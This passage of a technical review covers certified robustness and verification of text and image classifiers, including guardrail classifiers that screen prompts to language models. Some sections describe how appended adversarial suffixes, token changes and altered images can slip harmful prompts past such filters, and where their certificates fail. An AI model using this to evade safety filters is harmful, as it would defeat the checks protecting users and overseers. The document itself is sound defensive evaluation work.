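Test accuracy hardly changes from row to row, while the share of proved boxes changes by a factor of two to four. Adding the rewordings to the training data did not raise that share, and lowered it on the medical queries. A network can label every rewording correctly and still misclassify points between them, and the verifier looks for such points.

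Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the semantic boxes is the key to successful training. The medical results support this, with a gain of 16 points over training in cubes. On the robot questions the gain is only about three points, so most of the improvement there comes from adversarial training of either kind.

Casadio and colleagues also compared verifiers on the best medical combination (the last row). ERAN proved 57.36% of the boxes, Marabou 82.24% and α,β-CROWN 88.41%. They then tried zonotopes, boxes with slanted sides that fit the vectors more closely. Only CORA, an incomplete verifier, could handle these, and it proved 55.73% of the zonotopes but only 29.10% of the boxes.

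### How many sentences are inside the proved boxes

In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues drew each box around a sentence and up to 16 rewordings. Five had changed letters, six had changed words, and up to five came from Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023. This time they counted only the sentences inside boxes that Marabou verified. In some runs they first removed rewordings whose vectors pointed in a direction too different from the original's (cosine similarity of 0.6 or less).

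| Dataset | Training | Boxes proved | New sentences inside proved boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot | Adversarial | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| Robot | Adversarial, filtered | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Medical | Ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical | Adversarial | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Medical | Adversarial, filtered | 73.47% | 70.60% |

At best, the proved boxes contained 21.65% of the new sentences for the robot questions and 70.6% for the medical queries. These figures depend heavily on the embedding. With two larger embeddings based on GPT models, they were at most 13.5% and 25.5%, respectively.

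The last two columns are nearly equal in every row. The "new" sentences number 44,013 for the robot questions and 15,530 for the medical queries, exactly as many as the rewordings that Casadio and colleagues made of the positive sentences. If they are the same rewordings that were used to shape the boxes, each one lies in its own box by construction. The share of sentences inside proved boxes would then measure almost the same thing as the share of boxes proved, which would explain why the columns nearly match.

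The filtered medical result closely fits this explanation. The filter kept 96.2% of the rewordings, and Marabou proved 73.47% of the boxes. Multiplying the two gives 70.7%, compared with the reported 70.6%.

Developers do not need a proof for the 44,013 sentences already written down, because they can run the classifier on all of them and read the labels. A proof is valuable only for sentences outside that list, and the table does not show how many of those the boxes contain.

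The earlier figures, including the 47.67%, came from a test set that was generated separately, but by applying the same rules to the same sentences. Some of these rules have few possible outputs for a given sentence. For example, a short question with one verb has only one negation, so the test set probably repeats many of the sentences used to build the boxes.

A small calculation shows why fresh rewordings might do much worse. If n + 1 vectors are drawn at random from the same distribution, the last one is equally likely to have any rank in a given coordinate. It falls outside the range of the first n only if it is the smallest or the largest, so its chance of being inside is (n − 1)/(n + 1). For a sentence and its 16 rewordings, n is 17 and the chance is 89%. If the 30 coordinates vary independently, the chance of being inside the box is 0.89^30, or about 3%.

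The true figure may be much higher, because real coordinates are not independent and a sentence can also fall into a neighbouring sentence's box. But it could be lower, because users' messages come from a different distribution than these rewordings. Both datasets include test questions that were not used in training. Counting how many of those fall inside proved boxes would be a fairer measure, though counting users' own messages would be better still.

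### A test with held-out prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, measured coverage with sentences that were not used to build the regions. They studied guardrail classifiers, which screen the messages users send to a language model. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise toxic text. Following ANTONIO's approach, they drew rotated boxes around the vectors of 9,900 toxic prompts and checked how many of 100 other toxic prompts fell inside.

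A single box contained 83% of the held-out prompts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. When the prompts were divided into clusters and each cluster had its own box, the figures were about 61% for GPT-2 and at most 28% for Llama. Because there were only 100 prompts, each figure could be off by about ten points.

Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model scatters its representations of harmful text more widely. But the number of coordinates may explain much of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and the smallest GPT-2's have 768. By the formula above, with n = 9,900 and independent coordinates, a new prompt would fall inside the box 86% of the time with 768 coordinates and 44% with 4,096.

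Kezins and colleagues could not verify any of the boxes. They checked only the last step of each classifier, which calculates a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold. Interval bounds are exact for a single weighted sum, so the lowest sum in a box is easy to find. In every configuration, this sum was below the threshold, so each set of boxes contained a vector that the classifier would classify as harmless.

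Kezins and colleagues call these vectors "safety holes", but say they cannot turn one back into a prompt. The lowest point of a box is a corner where thousands of coordinates all take their least favourable values, and there may be no prompt whose vector is near it. The result shows that these boxes cannot support a guarantee, but not that any harmful prompt gets past the classifiers.

### Do the rewordings keep their meaning?

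The sentences in a semantic box are supposed to share one intended label. This assumes that the rewordings used to shape the box keep the original sentence's label, and that the embedding doesn't put sentences with other labels inside the box.

Casadio and colleagues checked the first assumption by asking two annotators to compare 290 rewordings with their originals. The table gives the first annotator's figure, then the second's.

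| Rewordings | Number | Label still right | Label wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, letters or words changed | 110 | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% | 11% / 10% |
| Robot, by Vicuna | 50 | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% | 2% / 6% |
| Medical, letters or words changed | 80 | 90% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 3% |
| Medical, by Vicuna | 50 | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% | 8% / 26% |

Vicuna's rewordings are more varied than the others but less reliable. It turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, dropping the question of whether the listener is human. It also reworded "Hair loss!" as "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!", which keeps the meaning but is not something a patient would write.

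The annotators often disagreed about which rewordings had kept their label. Their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself, since it isn't always clear whether a message calls for the chatbot to disclose what it is.

To check the second assumption, Casadio and colleagues introduced the embedding error, the percentage of boxes that contain at least one sentence from another class. They embedded rewordings of the negative sentences and looked for them inside the proved boxes. No medical box contained any of the 12,709 negative rewordings. For the robot questions, at worst 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained any, and those three together contained 101 of the 40,270 negative rewordings.

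The percentage is slightly too low because it seems to be calculated over all the boxes, including those that Marabou did not prove. In the worst case Marabou had proved about 740 boxes, and three of these is 0.4%, which is still low. Some of the errors come from doubtful labels in the dataset. For example, "are robot you you a" is labelled negative because it is ungrammatical, although shuffling the words of a real robot question can give almost the same string.

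But the embedding error does not cover the problem that the annotators found, because it counts only rewordings of sentences that were originally negative. When Vicuna changes the meaning of a positive sentence, the result is still labelled positive and helps to shape the box. Vicuna produced about four rewordings of each robot question. If a fifth of them have the wrong label, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%, of the boxes contain at least one mislabelled sentence. The true share may be lower, because the errors probably cluster on certain questions and the filter removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings. Even so, it could be hundreds of times the reported embedding error.

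A successful proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify a sentence of this kind as a question about being a robot, even if it is clearly about something else.

### A verified filter in front of a language model

Casadio and colleagues do not expect verifiers to catch up with the growth of language models, so they propose verifying a small classifier and placing it in front of the language model as a filter. When the filter detects a robot question or a medical query, it sends the message to a simple rule-based system that gives a fixed, approved answer. All other messages go to the language model.

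If the filter misses a robot question, the chatbot may claim to be human, which could break the law, whereas stopping a harmless message only gives the user an unhelpful reply. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only boxes of the positive class. The filter cannot miss a robot question inside a verified box, and a sentence with a different meaning that falls inside one causes only a false alarm.

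Part of the motivation was that language models did poorly at the same task. When Casadio and colleagues instructed Vicuna to give a fixed reply to every question asking whether it was a robot, it gave that reply to 58% of them, and about half of its fixed replies went to other messages. It said it was human at least five times. Vicuna is an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones.

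If only positive boxes are verified, a filter that calls every message positive would pass every proof. Adversarial training with the filtered boxes made the robot classifier call more messages positive. The share of robot questions it caught in the test set rose from 91.3% to 98.9%, but the share of flagged messages that were robot questions fell from 95.7% to 85.1%. If the test set is half positive, as the full dataset is, the classifier wrongly flagged about 17% of the negative messages, up from 4%. Many of those messages were written to resemble robot questions, so the rate should be lower in ordinary conversation. On the medical queries, the share of flagged messages that were correct fell much less, from 95.2% to 93.1%.

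The verifier has proved that the classifier gives the positive label to every vector in a proved box. Casadio and colleagues suggest that the filter should consult both the boxes and the classifier, so that the classifier can catch messages outside the boxes, but this catches no more messages than using the classifier alone. Developers can use the boxes to establish before release that the filter will catch certain messages, including ones nobody has written yet.

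That assurance currently covers much less than a test does. The same robot classifier caught 94.1% of the rewordings of the test questions, while its proved boxes contained 21.65% of the rewordings of known questions. For the medical queries, the figures were 94.9% and 70.6%. The proofs are certain where they apply, but most of the evidence that the robot filter works comes from testing. A chatbot's operator could measure how much the proofs add in use by embedding a sample of real robot questions from its logs and counting how many fall inside proved boxes.

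## Can a guarantee be stated over actual sentences instead?

Developers can define a region as a finite set of texts instead of a ball or a box. The set contains every text that they can produce from a known sentence through permitted changes, such as swapping words for listed substitutes, deleting words or mistyping letters. Somebody could type every text in the set, so a guarantee over the set has no embedding gap.

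These sets grow quickly. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five substitutes, there are six options in each position, which makes 6^20 or about 3.7 × 10^15 sentences. Limiting how many words may change at once keeps the set much smaller:

| Words that may change at once | Sentences in the set | Time to test them all at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 4,851 | 5 seconds |
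| 3 | 147,351 | 2.5 minutes |
| All 20 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 116,000 years |

### When testing is a proof

If a set of sentences is small enough, developers can run the classifier on every one. If every sentence gets the intended label, testing alone proves the claim, because no untested sentence is left that could be a counterexample.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) states guarantees over actual sentences from film reviews, which small networks classified as positive or negative. In one experiment, up to three letters could be mistyped, each as one neighbouring key. The sentence with the most possible versions had 205 such letters, which gave 1 + 205 + 20,910 + 1,414,910 = 1,436,026 versions with zero, one, two or three typos. In another experiment, up to three words could be replaced by synonyms, which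 gave at most 5,136 versions of a sentence.

The table shows test accuracy, accuracy under the HotFlip attack, and accuracy when a sentence counts as correct only if the network labels every variant correctly.

| Training | Typos: test / attacked / every variant | Synonyms: test / attacked / every variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% / 36.5% / 10.3% | 84.8% / 71.3% / 69.8% |
| Random variants added to the data | 79.8% / 37.8% / 13.7% | 85.4% / 72.7% / 71.6% |
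| Adversarial | 79.0% / 74.9% / 25.8% | 85.0% / 76.8% / 74.6% |
| For provability, with intervals | 74.2% / 73.1% / 73.1% | 81.7% / 77.2% / 76.5% |

After adversarial training, the network seemed to withstand typos on 74.9% of the test sentences when attacked with HotFlip, but the full check reduced this to 25.8%. HotFlip had missed a harmful variant for about half of the sentences. One such variant was "you've sern them a million times", which changed the predicted label from negative to positive. With synonyms, the attack overestimated robustness by only about two percentage points, probably because the sets of variants were much smaller.

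### Enclosing the sentences in boxes

Checking three typos was already infeasible for news articles. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) wanted a guarantee for IMDB film reviews in which every word may change at once. The median number of variants per review is then 10^31, so they needed a proof that did not require checking each one.

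Their networks represent each word by a vector that does not depend on the surrounding words. For each position in the review, the program finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of the original word and its substitutes. Together these boxes contain every variant of the review, and interval bound propagation then gives limits on the network's output. The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word, which can make a proof fail, but a successful proof holds for every variant. The guarantee is about the set of sentences, and the boxes are only a tool for proving it, unlike the sentence-embedding boxes of the previous section.

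Huang, Stanforth and colleagues needed a tighter shape, because a box around all sentences with up to three changes also contains sentences in which every word has changed. Let x be the vector of the whole sentence and p_1, …, p_M the vectors of the M sentences that are one change away. For up to δ changes, they use the shape whose corners are x and

x + δ·(p_m − x), for m = 1, …, M.

A sentence with δ changes in different positions is the average of δ of these corners, so it is inside the shape. The program calculates the first layer's values at each corner, takes the smallest and largest value for each neuron, and carries the resulting intervals through the later layers.

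Both groups trained their networks to keep the interval bounds tight. In the results of Jia and colleagues, accuracy under attack is again an upper limit and certified accuracy a lower one:

| Task and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews, convolutional network | Random variants added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
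| Film reviews, convolutional network | For provability | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another, summed word vectors | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another, summed word vectors | For provability | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the film-review network trained for provability, the two limits are less than one percentage point apart, even though a review can have 10^31 variants, too many to check individually. The proofs for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. With this training, test accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on the reviews and from 83% to 79% on the other task.

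The guarantee depends on the lists of substitutes. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight similar words for each word, and rejected substitutes that made the text too improbable according to a language model. They did not allow substitutes of substitutes. When they followed such chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 words fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no substitutes at all, so the guarantee covers no changes to almost half of the vocabulary.

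These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks had only a few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that intervals became too loose to certify anything for BERT. Its method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions.

### Hiding words at random

Randomised smoothing does not depend on the number of layers. A version for text, called RanMASK, hides most of the words in each copy of the input at random before the vote, instead of adding Gaussian noise.

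Suppose a text has n words, of which s stay visible, and an attacker changes d of them. The chance that all the changed words are hidden is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s positions out of n. Whenever the changed words are all hidden, the original and the altered text look identical to the classifier and get the same label. With 20 words, two of them visible, and four changed, this happens 120/190 = 63% of the time. The change can therefore affect at most 37% of the votes. If the winning label had 90% of the votes before, it still has at least 53%.

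This certificate of four changed words guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every text that differs from the original in at most four positions, whatever the new words are. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is about 5 × 10^19 texts. As with images, the certificate holds only with high probability.

The regions of Jia and colleagues allow all the words to change at once, but only to listed substitutes. Smoothing limits changes to a few words, but each can be replaced with any word, including its opposite. The intended label usually stays the same in a long review, where one word rarely changes the verdict, but it often changes in a four-word review.

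### Deleting words instead

Hiding words keeps the length of the text fixed, so the certificate does not cover added or removed words. Deleting words at random solves this. If an attacker inserts a word and the random deletion happens to remove it, the original text can leave the same remainder. Suppose the program deletes each word with probability q, and p(x) is the share of votes for the winning label on the text x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the bound for any text x′ that is r edits away, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word:

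p(x′) ≥ p(x) − 1 + q^r.

With two labels, the right-hand side must stay above one half. For q = 0.9, this allows at most six edits even if the original vote is unanimous, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on text length, because a long text can lose a larger share of its words and still be recognisable. In one setting for IMDB, it keeps about 23 words of any review longer than 230 words. For a 1,000-word review, the deletion rate q is then 0.977, and the limit rises to 29 replaced words. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

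They compared both versions against deletion at a fixed rate of 90%. The underlying classifier is always RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. Each cell in the last three columns gives test accuracy and the average number of certified edits, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

| Texts | Average words | RoBERTa alone | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
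| IMDB reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam and other email | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Reliable and unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

(The main table of results in *AdaptDel* has mislabelled rows for IMDB and the emails. The assignment here follows a second table in the same publication.)

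Smoothing works much better on spam than on reviews, presumably because a spam email contains many signs that it is spam, while the verdict of a review may depend on a few words. AdaptDel+ certifies twice as many edits as AdaptDel on the emails, with a small loss of accuracy, but brings no gain on the two kinds of reviews.

The certificates cover an average of about three edits in a 231-word review, so they leave out most rewordings. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers on 200 reviews with TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with similar ones. AdaptDel's accuracy fell from 86% to 48.5%. This drop is consistent with the certificates, because TextFooler may change more words than they cover. The researchers describe edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

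### Filling the gaps with synonyms

A text with most of its words missing is hard to classify, which lowers the vote for the right label. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to repair the text before classifying it. A language model first removes unimportant words. The program then hides some of the remaining words at random, fills the gaps with similar words, and groups the resulting sentences by meaning. Only sentences in the largest group count toward the vote.

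The classifier was ChatGPT-3.5, an old model by now, run on 1,000 altered versions of each input. On average, the guarantee covered changes to 1.58 words in film-review sentences, compared with 1.24 for RanMASK. The corresponding figures were 3.51 and 2.78 for news topics, and 1.16 and 0.80 for school mathematics problems.

There are several reasons to doubt that these numbers are guarantees:

- The radius counts changes to the shortened text. An attacker changes the full text, which may lead the language model to keep different words.
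- The proof requires that two texts with the same visible words produce the same repaired text. In the worked example, however, the filler is a word similar to the hidden one. If the program looks up synonyms of the hidden word, an attacker's change to that word can carry over into the repaired text.
- The bound contains a factor for how often a visible change alters the answer. A value of 1 is always safe, but Wang and colleagues use a smaller estimate that assumes the classifier's answer is unrelated to which words are visible.

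It is therefore safer to treat the radii as estimates of stability. A valid certificate would not be desirable for the mathematics problems, because a certificate of one changed word covers replacing "three" with "four", and changing a number should usually change the answer.

### Classifiers that screen prompts

For guardrail classifiers, Kezins and colleagues chose regions of vectors and could verify none of them. Guarantees over actual prompts are possible if the attacker may only append text. In a method called erase-and-check, a filter examines the prompt and also the versions without its last token, its last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The filter rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful. If an attacker appends up to d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the versions is the original prompt, so the filter rejects the altered prompt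 whenever it would have judged the original harmful. This again replaces a proof with a full check of a small set. However, checking more versions makes the filter more likely to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend smoothing to prompts that combine text with an image. They study LLaVA-Guard, a classifier that judges such prompts against a written safety policy. In their 400 main examples, taken from a collection of hateful memes, LLaVA-Guard classifies the text and image as safe separately but unsafe together.

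The attacker may append tokens and change the image within a set Euclidean distance. Separate certificates for text and image do not cover this attack, because each is valid only if the other input stays the same. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image and has a 25% chance of replacing each appended token with a random one. The program uses the share of noisy copies that LLaVA-Guard classifies as unsafe to calculate how low that share could fall under any permitted combination of changes.

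| Smoothing | Average certified image distance | Average certified number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 with one appended token | 3.07 |

The averages are for the 100 examples on which at least one method certified anything. There were almost no certificates with five or more appended tokens. If the attacker can change tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average drops to 1.02 tokens for text-only smoothing and 0.33 for the joint method. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to change the model's decision.

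Three tokens, usually about a dozen characters, are few compared with known attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the suffixes in one set of attacks on the language model Llama 2 averaged 95 characters. It also gives a guarantee against such long suffixes for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt. But this guarantee assumes that the attack stops working once k characters of the suffix have changed, which nobody can prove for an attack they have not seen.

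The certificates of Delattre and colleagues also depend on an extremely low threshold. The smoothed classifier labels a prompt "unsafe" if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies is classified as unsafe. An attacker therefore has to make practically all copies look safe, but a harmless prompt can also cross the threshold easily. The certified distances and token counts cover only unsafe prompts, so they do not reflect these false alarms. The full calculation takes about 500 seconds per prompt on a fast graphics processor, far too slow for a chatbot. A faster version takes 44 seconds but certifies less.

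### Rules instead of word swaps

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) object that robustness to word swaps captures only a small part of what people do with language. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" gives "the film was nice" the same label, but the guarantee does not cover "an enjoyable thriller". They add that automatically chosen substitutes can change the meaning, because words such as "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors.

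They propose to replace word swaps with linguistic rules. A rule turns a text into a set of other texts, which may have different words, a different structure and even a different right label. For example, a negation rule turns "the movie was good" into "it is false that the movie is good", and the classifier should now answer "negative". An ideal judge, in practice a person or a carefully designed template, rejects texts that no longer fit the task. If p is the classifier's performance on the task, it is semantically robust to the rule, with tolerance τ, when

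average performance on the generated texts ≥ p − τ.

The results support their objection to relying on test accuracy. Small networks with about 90% test accuracy on film-review sentences got only 40–48% of the negated sentences right, which is no better than guessing. BERT, which also had 90% test accuracy, got 79% of the negated sentences right. Adding examples of negation to the training data raised the accuracy of one type of small network, the LSTM, from 48% to 64%.

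La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also found that networks trained with intervals were mostly no better on the rules than ordinary ones. On sentences with mixed sentiment, such as praise for an actor in a bad film, the accuracy of one type of network fell from 47% to about 29%. They had trained these networks on small balls around word vectors, not on sets of substitute words like those of Jia and colleagues. The experiment is therefore evidence against using balls, but only indirect evidence against word-swap guarantees.

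Their replacement, semantic robustness, is an average over generated sentences. It is a test score on a better-chosen test set, and unlike a guarantee, it allows exceptions. Giving up the guarantee seems unnecessary when the rules are templates. A template such as "This … movie is not … …" with ten words for each gap produces 1,000 sentences, so developers can check them all. If the classifier labels every one correctly, they have a proof for the whole set, including the change of label that negation requires. The small networks would fail this check, but a better classifier might pass.

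### Which messages the sets contain

Every member of a set of sentences is a text that the classifier could receive, whereas a small ball of vectors may contain no sentence other than the original. However, a new film review is almost never an old one with some words swapped, so even a set with 10^31 members probably contains no other real review. Sets built around short messages such as "are you a robot?" may contain more real inputs, because many people type these messages with small variations and typos.

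As with images, developers can avoid relying on old examples by calculating a certificate for each message as it arrives. This certificate can rule out tampering only if the set around the received message includes the original. Edit distance guarantees this because it is the same in both directions, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out. Lists of similar words don't guarantee it, because "film" may be among the eight words closest to "movie" even if "movie" is not among the eight closest to "film". A word-swap certificate for the received text may therefore not cover the original.

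The main omission is free paraphrase. Word-swap sets leave out every rewording that adds, removes or reorders words. Edit-distance sets can include such changes, but a paraphrase usually needs more edits than a reversal of meaning. Turning "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller" takes four word edits, while turning it into "the movie was bad" or "the movie was not good" takes one. Any edit-distance region large enough to include the paraphrase therefore includes both reversals, and a certificate for that region guarantees that all four sentences get the same label.

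## How can a classifier still err inside a verified region?

A verifier has proved that the classifier gives every input in a verified region the label intended for the region's centre. The classifier can still be wrong if the correct label changes somewhere in the region, because the proof then guarantees that it mislabels the inputs whose correct label differs. It can also be wrong if the program that runs in practice calculates different numbers from the network in the proof.

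The correct label can change within a region, as the text examples showed. An edit-distance region around "the movie was good" includes "the movie was bad", and Vicuna changed the meaning of some of the robot questions it reworded. The correct label can also change within a ball around an image if the ball is large enough.

### Digits that change inside the ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes to an image that stay within the allowed radius but alter its correct label. They used MNIST, the only image task on which researchers had achieved robustness at large radii. If each pixel's brightness can change by up to 0.4 (ε = 0.4), someone can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new stroke with a brightness of 0.4, which may be enough to turn one digit into another.

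A program took a test image and looked for the training image of a different digit that was closest to it after small shifts and rotations. It then altered the test image to resemble that training image, changing it as much as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original one.

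| Permitted change | Made by | Images in which people saw another digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% |
| Each pixel ± 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Each pixel ± 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Each pixel ± 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Each pixel ± 0.4 | Hand | 88% |
| Any change to a few pixels (26 on average) | Program | 55% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 on the images for that radius. The network agreed with people on 63% of the images made by the program and 12% of those made by hand. In both cases, its error rate equals the share of images in which people saw another digit, as one would expect if the network's answer hardly ever changes.

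The proofs behind the 87% are correct, but they don't show that the network is right throughout the balls. If 87% of the balls are verified and 88% contain an image of another digit, at least 75% are verified and also contain such an image. In each of these, the network provably gives the same answer throughout the ball, and that answer is wrong for at least one image in it. For the MNIST network in an earlier section, which has a certified accuracy of 94.0%, the same calculation for ε = 0.3 gives at least 20% of balls that would be verified and contain another digit. This estimate is rough because it relies on 50 handmade images.

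Training for robustness made these errors more common. For ε = 0.3, people saw a different digit in 21 of the program's images. An ordinary network gave the new digit for a third of them, but a network adversarially trained for that radius gave it for none. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks for different radii, those trained for larger radii agreed with people less often, and even those trained for radii below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary network.

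Ordinary test images do not expose this fault. MNIST digits are neat and centred, so a network can rely on clues that work only in this collection. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of up to 0.4, but it is little help with handwriting in general. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks' labels match people's more often, but at large radii these networks still did worse than an ordinary network.

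### What the distances between classes show

At smaller radii, measuring how far apart the classes are might rule out such errors. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measures this distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, for four image collections including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Usual ε | Twice the usual ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
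|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images: a pair of duplicates with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

All four distances are more than twice the usual ε, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap. A classifier can therefore be constant on every ball and still label each centre correctly. The nearest-neighbour classifier from an earlier section does this, because its answer stays the same up to half the distance from each image to the closest image of another class.

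This classifier extends each image's label to its surroundings. The distances between known images do not show whether a person would agree with the labels it gives to the points in between. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, for example, the balls around images of different digits do not overlap, because twice the radius is 0.6 and the smallest measured distance between such images is 0.737. Yet people saw another digit in 21–26% of the altered images. These images are not in the dataset, so the distance measurements did not include them.

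The right label can also change within the usual radius for CIFAR-10, which lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached a record 74% accuracy under attack at this radius. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong under attack. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

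By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label. For 39% of these, about 280 images or 2.8% of the full test set, the network and most of the people chose the same class, which differed from the label. A classifier that agreed with people everywhere would have to change its answer inside those balls, so its certified accuracy at this radius could not exceed about 97%. The study is small and its raters were the researchers, but the attack was designed to mislead a network, not to find every ball that contains another class, so it may have missed some.

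Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, set a noise limit of 27/255, half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes, and treat any loss of accuracy from random noise up to that limit as avoidable. This is reasonable for random noise, which is very unlikely to make a new object appear in an image. It would be unsafe for deliberately chosen changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

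Some images may not have a single right label even before anyone changes them. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that seems to show a cat but could show the back of a dog. If such an image is a cat with probability 0.7, even the best possible classifier is wrong about it 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all images is called the Bayes error:

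Bayes error = E[1 − max over labels k of P(Y = k given X)].

Requiring one answer throughout a ball mixes the label probabilities of neighbouring images, which increases the unavoidable error. Zhang and Sun estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% at ε = 2/255, but this limit is uncertain because nobody knows the true label probabilities. One network in the 2026 verification competition already has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at that radius, with another 6.6% of the test images undecided. It would exceed the estimated limit if a quarter of the undecided images were certified.

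### Wrong answers with large certificates

A ball can also be too small, since people still recognise objects after changes much larger than the usual ε, such as a change in lighting. This matters when a program calculates a certificate for each image as it arrives. The certificate rules out that an attacker altered the predicted class with a small change, but an attacker can choose a larger change that produces a misclassified image which also gets a certificate.

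*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that makes a classifier give an image the wrong label and still certify it. The attack changes brightness smoothly across the image and by similar amounts in each colour, so the result looks like natural shading even though its distance from the original is large. In randomised smoothing, the certified radius depends on how many noisy copies of the image get the same label, so the attack makes the classifier give as many copies as possible the same wrong label. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook.

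The attack found a wrongly labelled version of every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photograph on which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. These are the average certified radii:

| Images | Noise σ | Radius, original images | Radius, altered images with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
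| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues' statement that the altered images had larger radii on average than the originals is true for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the radii were clearly smaller in two of the three settings. The ImageNet attack was weaker because it tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels.

They also attacked networks that other researchers had trained with CROWN-IBP for ε = 8/255. About 33% of the altered images got a wrong label with a certificate, so a user who trusted certified answers would have accepted those errors. By comparison, only 28–29% of the original images got the right label with a certificate.

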